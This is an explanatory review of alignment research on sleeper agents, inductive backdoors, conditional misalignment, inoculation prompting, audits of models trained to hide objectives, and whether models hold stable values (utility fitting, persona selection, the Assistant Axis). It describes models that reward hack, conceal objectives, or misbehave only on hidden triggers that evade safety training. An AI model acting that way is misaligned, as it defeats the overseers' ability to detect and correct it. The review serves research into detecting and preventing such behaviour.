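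A habit trained in one context can also appear in others. When OpenAI trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, its rewards accidentally favoured mentions of goblins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a further rise in goblin mentions in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

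### Planted and inferred triggers

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported training "sleeper agents", models trained to behave harmfully only when a trigger was present. Under some conditions, the behaviour persisted through safety training with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on prompts designed to make it misbehave.

The parts of the network that respond to a trigger may also have ordinary uses. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on triggers that make a model switch languages. These triggers activated many of the attention heads that normally encode the output language.

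A model can also infer much of a conditional disposition from harmless data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. The model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for that format, it could speak as Hitler and give misaligned answers on other subjects.

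In an inductive backdoor, even the trigger is missing from the training data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of that series. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. It apparently inferred the link between the date and those goals from what it had learned about the films. A developer searching the training data would have found neither the trigger nor any murderous goals.

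### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Training can unintentionally produce emergent misalignment that shows only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual open questions and was as truthful as before. But on three questions reworded to mention fishing or the sea, between 1.4 and 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

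The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with examples of helpful, harmless chat. On ordinary prompts, under 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and under 2.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, 22.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned with only 20 per cent insecure code in the data.

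Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 good examples, 0.41 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is ten times the rate without the prompt, but that is about ten answers in 2,400, so it is much weaker evidence of a hidden disposition than the results from mixed data.

They suggest that fine-tuning has a general effect and a conditional one, and that these remedies mainly reduce the general effect. Let $g$ be the general push towards bad answers and $c$ the extra push when the cue is present. The bad examples all contain the cue, so they constrain only the total, $g + c$. Suppose they require a total of 4. Gradient descent from zero changes both numbers equally, so training on bad examples alone gives $g = c = 2$. If good examples without the cue then reduce $g$ to 0, a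 push of 2 remains when the cue is present. If the good examples are mixed in from the start, only $g = 0$ and $c = 4$ fit all the data. This would explain why mixing left more conditional misalignment than later training did.

A similar split may have occurred in the experiment where the insecure code was requested for a security course, a framing that seemed to prevent broad misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar teaching context. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3 per cent.

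In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found further evidence in a more realistic training process. They studied models that had become misaligned after learning to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

### Inoculation prompting

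Developers can also change what a model generalises by changing the prompts it trains on. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then removes it when the model goes into use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at about the same time, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

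Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, aiming to teach it the capitals but not the Spanish. Their only change to the usual training was to add a system prompt to every example stating that the model always speaks Spanish. When they tested the model without that prompt, it almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. A model trained without the prompt learned both habits.

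Researchers trained models on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, using a prompt that described the assistant as malicious. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions.

#### Why the trait generalises less

The usual explanation is that the prompt accounts for the unwanted trait, so training has less reason to change the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* expresses this in terms of probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that training aims to give an answer $y$, and $\pi_0$ the original model's probability for it. The remaining pressure to learn the answer depends on $\log(q/\pi_0)$. With a neutral prompt $C_0$ and an inoculation prompt $C_s$,

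$$\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)} = \log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}$$

The last term measures how much the prompt already raises the probability of the trained behavior. Suppose the training target is a probability of 0.8 for a Spanish answer that originally has a probability of 0.01. The pressure is $\log 80$, or about 4.4. If the prompt raises the original probability to 0.4, the pressure falls to $\log 2$, or about 0.7. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this effect "explaining away". Asking for Spanish doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

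On this account, the prompt should work only if the model connects it with the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training Qwen2.5-7B to speak Spanish when told that it was Bob. Telling the model that it was Bob then inoculated it against Spanish. The approach worked less well with Alice, a second character whom they had linked to capital letters.

#### Is the trait only tied to the prompt?

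The objection is that the model may have learned to show the trait only when it sees the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also stop a trait from spreading to other contexts, and can suppress wanted traits too. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt between examples restored the wanted traits but also brought back more of the unwanted ones.

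Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared the two explanations by training Qwen2.5-7B on intensely "evil" answers. The model's evil score was 91.7 out of 100 when it was trained without protection and 31.6 when it was trained with inoculation prompts. Random sentences and neutral instructions barely helped, leaving 97 and 95 per cent of the unprotected score, so an arbitrary cue was not enough to protect the model in this case.

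Two of their other results support the objection. Most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training, so the trait was partly tied to its training context. In a sycophancy test, one fixed inoculation prompt reduced the score from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, but drawing from three prompts reduced it only to 41.1. If a prompt worked only by bringing out the trait, three suitable prompts should do about as well as one. Both explanations seem to be partly right.

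Grant and colleagues also measured how strongly training pushed the activations along the evil persona vector. Inoculation reduced this push almost to zero. But inoculation still worked when they removed that part of the gradient, so a weaker push along one direction can't fully explain why inoculation works.

Dubiński and colleagues found that context can strongly affect whether a model shows a learned persona, in ways that are hard to predict. Without inoculation, models trained on Hitler's biography identified as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a prompt asked for the unusual format. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1 per cent of the time without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt present, the rate was nearly 100 per cent. Some prompts that gave the opposite instruction, or shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt, also brought the persona back.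 A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so these results may not be typical.

Conditional misalignment was weaker when the training answers were closer to what the model would write itself. After training on deliberate falsehoods, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6 per cent of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6 per cent if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. These two effects may partly explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, where models write their own answers and reasoning.

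#### Attempts to close the gap

Inoculation was less successful when Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming tasks with a flawed automatic grader. Without protection, the model exploited the flaw in 42 to 55 per cent of its answers, depending on which of four prompts it was given. With inoculation, it did so in 23 to 45 per cent. Their own method, which penalises changes to the model's answers under its default prompt, reduced the rate to at most 0.2 per cent and kept most of the improvement in accuracy.

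The same kind of penalty can also create a disposition that depends on the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, the penalty reduced the rate of hacking from 69.5 to 10.7 per cent under prompts other than the training prompt, but the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 74.2 per cent. The training examples showed the model the exploit directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model had to discover it, and the penalty may have made that less likely.

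In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues address accidental triggers by inoculating only some of the examples. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negations of the inoculation prompt, which gives the model evidence that similar wording alone doesn't call for the trait. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah (2026) instead add consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with or without a cue. They found that it reduced the misalignment that remained after inoculation.

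Negation remains difficult for these methods. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks bad examples with an invented token, and models often still misbehaved when told in the prompt that the token did not apply. Suppressing a trait may also fail to teach the right behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

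### Looking for a hidden objective

A model's activations or weights might reveal a disposition that its answers don't show. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

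The successful teams used sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the behaviour. The result therefore shows that the extra access helped, but not how much the features contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared individual tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. Using chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful tool, which used a second language model to write varied text for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

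Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, where a model had learned to criticise proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders, because features related to AI governance directed it to the right subject. But it also found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs using generated text, so reading the activations was not the only way to find it.

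Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped the agent find this. A tool that made the model write users' messages revealed the condition in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. It worked because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The sparse autoencoder tool read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts met the condition, the relevant features may have been inactive, like the neuron in the earlier example.

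Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models report such conditions themselves. They fine-tuned many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that made each copy describe its own behaviour. Adding the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy can make that copy describe a behaviour the auditor hasn't been told about. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for generated text, which would reduce the lead to about one percentage point.

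The adapter was also tested on an open replication of the model that Marks and colleagues had audited. With the adapter, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 reward-model biases, compared with two without it, but never the objective that linked them. An auditor could therefore learn many of a model's habits without learning why it has them.

The behaviours in these audits may also be easier to find than a disposition that arose during ordinary training, because researchers implanted them through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to naturally occurring behaviours.

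A conditional disposition is in the weights even when no prompt activates it, so an auditor might find it without guessing the condition. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests this on small models that agree with a user's wrong answer only when a trigger is present. The auditor compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few ordinary fine-tuned copies, without running the suspect model or knowing anything about the trigger. This comparison can reveal only what fine-tuning added, so it would miss a conditional disposition that the original model already had.

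## One set of values, many characters, or neither?

When a cue in a prompt makes a model give harmful answers, the cue may be revealing values the model always had or bringing out a different character with its own values. Or the model may have no stable values, and its answers may depend on small details of the prompt. Researchers have published evidence for all three possibilities.

One formula can express the disagreement. Suppose a model has to choose between outcomes $x$ and $y$, and let $m$ be the log-odds that it chooses $x$:

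$$m = u_c(x) - u_c(y) + b_f$$

Here $u_c(x)$ is how much the character $c$ brought out by the context values $x$. The last term, $b_f$, is the effect of the question's format, such as a tendency to pick the first option. A model with one set of values has the same $u$ in every context, while a model with many characters has a different $u$ for each character. In a model without stable values, the differences in $u$ are small or erratic, and $b_f$ determines many of the choices.

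### Fitting a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that models have one coherent set of values. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10 per cent. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and presented the outcomes in both orders.

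They then tested whether a single scale could explain the choices. Each outcome $o$ gets a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$, so the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns $z$ into a probability. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 0, a large sum of money 1 and lower poverty 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the money over the kayak 84 per cent of the time, and lower poverty over the kayak 98 per cent of the time. The fit has 1,000 adjustable numbers, but 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so it would match an arbitrary set of choices badly.

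Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, under 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Linear probes also predicted the utilities from activations, more accurately in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This last result matters most for the causal claim because it connects the forced choices to free-form answers.

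The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed much the same across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and rewordings of the questions. Placing the questions after long software engineering logs made little difference.

But coherent choices need not come from a single set of values. In another test, the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce very different utilities, and a good fit under one prompt doesn't show that the model has no others. The model could still have a single set of values, the one it shows without a role, and only be acting when it answers as Trump. The forced choices alone aren't enough to determine whether it is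 acting or its values have changed.

#### How many lives for one?

The most disputed result concerns human lives. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

If $a$ is the same for both countries, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is $e^{(b_J-b_A)/a}$. This ratio can be large even when the preference is weak, because a small $a$ means that the choices hardly depend on the number of lives. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.23 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is ten to one, but with variances of 0.5 the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59 per cent of the time.

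In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two rating scales. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that added a neutral option. They conclude that the model constructs such answers in response to the format of the question.

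Both results are compatible with a weak preference that appears only when the model has to choose. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to call all lives equal regardless of how it behaves elsewhere, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. The neutral option therefore weakens the case for calling these exchange rates deeply ingrained, but it doesn't explain why one scale predicts choices among 500 unrelated outcomes so well.

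### The persona selection model

The politician test fits better with the idea that a model can speak as many characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) and credit it to several earlier writers. Their account has three main premises.

The first is that pretraining teaches a network to simulate characters, because predicting text often requires a model of the writer or speaker. Suppose a story's hero has to recommend a colleague for a job he secretly wants himself. To predict what he does, the network needs some representation of his ambitions and loyalty.

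Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose replies the network predicts in conversations with users. Each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training strengthens the traits that make the trained reply more likely. Training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than a single fixed one, and a conversation can narrow that range further.

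The third premise is that the Assistant's traits explain most of what users see. On this account, values belong to the character rather than the network, much as a murderer's motives in a novel belong to the murderer, not the author. The account allows post-training to add skills that no earlier character had, such as the syntax for calling a software tool.

Some of the evidence is behavioural. In an answer about why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, promised to deliver products in person while wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a reference to its secret goal, the model went on to name that goal as making paperclips, a familiar goal in stories about dangerous AI. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded any of these responses, but all of them are plausible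 for a human or a fictional AI.

The account also explains why the effects of narrow training can spread, and why asking for a bad behaviour during training limits the spread. In another example, from 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. A model that only copied the form of its training examples would not have done so.

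Interpretability provides a third kind of evidence. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually keep working after post-training, so many of the same features remain in use. Some features respond to sycophancy or secrecy in human characters, and when researchers add them to the Assistant's activations, the Assistant shows the same behaviour. The persona features behind emergent misalignment fit this pattern too. Marks and colleagues warn that features created in post-training may be harder to interpret, in which case researchers would mostly find the reused ones.

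#### Could it explain any result?

Critics object that the persona selection model explains results after the fact and could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had left models harmless, supporters could have said that the models had correctly inferred a careless programmer.

Supporters reply that the training examples look deliberate, and that they predict only that the trained model will be more malicious than the original. Such a rise can be compatible with the critics' point. Suppose that 1 per cent of plausible authors are malicious, 19 per cent careless and 80 per cent careful, and that they would leave a particular security hole with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. Among authors who leave the hole, the shares are 6, 66 and 28 per cent. An author who leaves it is therefore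 about six times as likely to be malicious as before, but is probably just careless.

The size of the effect depends on these probabilities. Marks and colleagues don't estimate them, so their account predicts the direction of a change better than its size. In some cases, though, it would be hard to predict the opposite direction. For example, it would be odd to expect archaic bird names to make a model sound more modern, and training a model to use them made it claim that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

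A similar objection applies to how the theory handles unfavourable evidence. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and meaningless strings of characters can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is still portraying the Assistant in these cases, but badly. This may be right, but if every mistake a human wouldn't make counts as a bad portrayal, no such mistake can be evidence against the theory.

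Another criticism is that long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks could change the Assistant until it resembles no character in the pretraining data, and the distinction between the character and the network would then mean little. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training could produce goals that belong to no character, but they had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training.

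#### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Even if the Assistant explains most behaviour, some other part of the system might have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one end, the "shoggoth" view (named after a monster from horror fiction) is that the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the operating system view is that the network only runs the simulation and all goals belong to the characters in it.

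The router view falls between these two views. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve a goal none of them has. Suppose developers train a well-informed model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could portray an expert who lies, or it could switch, for that subject only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would deceive the user, and an auditor looking for a dishonest character would not find one.

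Another character could also be behind the Assistant, like an actor who sometimes changes a part for personal reasons. Or the network may be following a story, such as one in which a helpful AI slowly becomes corrupt, even though the Assistant has no plan to do so.

One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences appear outside its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that offered a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a plan for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the model consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually split close to evenly between the two results.

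A pure predictor of text should treat the coin as fair, so post-training has changed more than what the network writes as the Assistant. This result fits the one-set account, in which the preference belongs to the network. Marks and colleagues give two other explanations. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to expect stories to go the way the Assistant would like.

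### The Assistant Axis

If a model has many characters and a default, we should be able to measure from its activations how far it has moved from that default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a measure in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis*. They chose 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. The models answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role.

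Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. In partial role-play, the model answering took on some of the character but still identified as an AI. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the tokens of full and partial answers separately, so one role could produce two vectors. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions captured 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The roles were arranged in nearly the same way along the first direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters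 were at the other.

On the leading direction, the default Assistant lay almost at the edge of this range, at 0.03 on a scale where 0 is an extreme role and 0.5 is halfway between the extremes. On the next nine directions, it lay between 0.27 and 0.50. The main way characters differ is therefore, roughly, how much they resemble the Assistant. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the leading direction was above 0.71.

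The method may explain part of this pattern, because many of the vectors came in pairs that differed in whether the model still called itself an AI. That difference alone would create variation between the Assistant and other characters. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the leading direction again ran from traits typical of the Assistant, such as calm and conscientious, to traits discouraged in it, such as flippant and bitter.

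#### Before post-training

The axis seems to exist before a model becomes an assistant. When Lu and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Gemma's answers to its base model, they found almost the same leading directions in both. But both models processed the same text, so the similarity could partly reflect the text itself.

Steering gives better evidence. The researchers added the axis from the fine-tuned models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models' completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters from pretraining, with its identity as an AI added later.

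Steering the fine-tuned models away from the Assistant made it easier for them to lose that identity. When told to act as an economist and asked about its origins, Qwen normally named its developer. After moderate steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

#### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues studied longer exchanges by having three frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature, although the simulated users weren't trying to get around their safeguards.

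The researchers call this persona drift, but the movement depended mostly on the latest message. The user's message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant, while personal disclosures and demands that it describe its experience moved it away. In one conversation that began with a jailbreak, ordinary requests for explanations brought Qwen back, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the runs. This resembles the coding sessions in which drift appeared early and did not keep growing.

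Moving away from the Assistant end of the axis makes harmful answers more likely but does not determine them. In one test with Qwen, the model played one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. Across such tests, the correlation between the model's distance from the Assistant and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, and other directions must represent what the new character values.

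#### Limiting activations

If moving along the axis causes the harm, preventing the movement should reduce it. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls below a minimum $\tau$ along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one. Suppose $v$ is $(1,0)$ and $\tau$ is 0.5. Ordinary steering would move both $(0.2,1)$ and $(0.8,1)$, but this method changes $(0.2,1)$ to $(0.5,1)$ and leaves $(0.8,1)$ as it is.

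They applied the limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to request harmful material, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly. The researchers had chosen the layers and the limit using the same kinds of test, so a developer may get somewhat worse results with new prompts.

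They also replayed several conversations that had gone badly. In one, Qwen had called a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness a pioneer. In another, Llama had encouraged a user who expressed suicidal thoughts. With the limit in place, Qwen gave more measured answers and Llama recognised the user's distress. These are single examples with simulated users, but they suggest that position along the axis affects behaviour in ordinary conversation as well as under jailbreaks.

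The experiments support the idea of a default character that context can displace. They don't show that each of the other characters has a coherent set of values, because the researchers measured identity and harmful answers rather than priorities. All three models were also dense, non-frontier models without reasoning training.

### Answers that change with the question

Both accounts so far assume that either the model or a character has fairly consistent values. Khan and colleagues tested this by asking five large models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number.

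These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between 15 countries. But countries' average answers differ much less than individual people's answers do, so this threshold is lower than it may seem.

In a less direct test, the models compared job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The results on hierarchy changed little in any of these variations.

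Asking the models to answer as people from a particular country also worked poorly. Their answers were 6.1 times as far from the human ones as countries' answers were from one another, and still 1.9 times as far after the researchers optimised the prompts. Here too, comparing single models with national averages probably makes the gap look larger. Khan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kovač and others in which different ways of getting a model to adopt a perspective gave inconsistent results.

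#### After a chat about chess

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) kept the questions the same and changed the conversation before them. Each of 21 models exchanged a few messages with a copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, none of which should affect anyone's values. It then answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

When the models had no assigned role, the researchers correlated each model's ranking of the ten values after one topic with its ranking after another. The correlation was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and 0.73 for Qwen-72B, but only 0.17 for the base version of Llama-2-70B and 0.47 for its chat version. Every model fine-tuned for instructions or chat was more stable than its base model. Post-training could explain this by establishing a default character, but it could also just make models better at following the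 questionnaire's instructions.

Values were less stable when models played assigned characters. Kovač and colleagues had the models play 60 characters from Tolkien's novels and checked whether the characters who scored highest on a value after one topic also did so after another. For example, if Gandalf scores higher than Sauron on benevolence after a conversation about chess, he should still score higher after a joke. The most stable model had a correlation of only 0.43, and stability fell further in longer conversations. When the models played 50 real people, the highest correlation was 0.50.

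These correlations compare characters with one another, while the earlier ones compare values within one model, so the two sets can't be compared directly. Even so, low stability in assigned roles is a serious objection to the claim that naming a character reliably brings out that character's values.

#### What averaging can recover

Supporters of stable values reply that a model's answers can change with the format of the question while its values stay the same. If a model tends to choose the first option, reversing the order changes the sign of $b_f$ in the formula at the start of this section. Suppose the difference in value is 0.2 in favour of $x$ and the push towards the first option is 1. The log-odds of choosing $x$ are then 1.2 when $x$ comes first and −0.8 when it comes second. The choice usually flips, but the average of the two log-odds is still 0.2, the difference in value.

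Mazeika and colleagues present evidence that a model's habit of favouring one answer letter matters most when it has little preference between the outcomes. On pairs where the models were unsure, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Treating this behaviour as indifference, by averaging over both orders of the options, made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This averaging should not have helped if the habit had been hiding random answers.

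Later tests, such as Value Portrait, also average over several versions of each question, but averaging removes a bias only if the versions shift the answers in opposite directions. For example, reversing the options would cancel a preference for the first one, but not a tendency to give more extreme ratings after writing an explanation. In use, a model answers one version of a question, so a difference of 0.2 may have little effect on what it does.

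### Predictions for a new context

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when the context changes:

| Change | One set of values | Many characters | No stable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options appear in a new order | Clear preferences stay | Clear preferences stay | Many answers change |
| The user begins to confide in the model | Priorities stay | Priorities may shift together, as the character changes | Answers shift without a pattern |
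| The prompt assigns a role | The model performs, but its own priorities remain underneath | The role's priorities replace the default ones | The role is inconsistent across topics |

No column fits all the existing results. GPT-4o's utilities stayed stable when questions were reworded, but models' answers to opinion surveys often changed. Emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant, but Lu and colleagues leave how such shifts relate to values to future research. The simulated politicians had distinct priorities, while the simulated Tolkien characters were unstable. This difference might come from the age of the models or the kind of test, since no study has used the same method on both.

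A more decisive experiment would measure values and activations together. Researchers could fit utilities to one model's choices in several conversations, vary the question format within each, and record the model's position on the Assistant Axis. If the model's values depend on which character it is playing, utilities fitted in one conversation should predict choices in another less well the further the model has moved along the axis, but should still hold across formats within a conversation. If its choices depend on the format, predictions should fail when the format changes, even if the model's position hardly does. If it has a single set of values, predictions should hold across both conversations and formats.

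Activation capping, which keeps the model near the Assistant end of the axis, would add a causal test. If a user's distress changes a model's priorities by changing its character, capping should restore the usual priorities. If the priorities stay changed, something else must be the cause, perhaps a shift in a direction that the axis doesn't capture.

Telling one underlying set of values apart from a convincing performance is harder. One test is to look at choices that a role leaves open. For example, a politician's public record doesn't determine whether they would prefer a kayak or a horse, so a model playing that politician should fall back on its usual preference if it has its own values underneath. But the result would be the same if the Assistant character's preferences leaked into other characters.

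Researchers could separate two of the explanations for the coin experiment by placing the coin toss in a tragedy, where readers expect events to go badly. A network that had only learned what kind of story to expect should then write "tails" more often, while a network with a preference of its own should still favour "heads".
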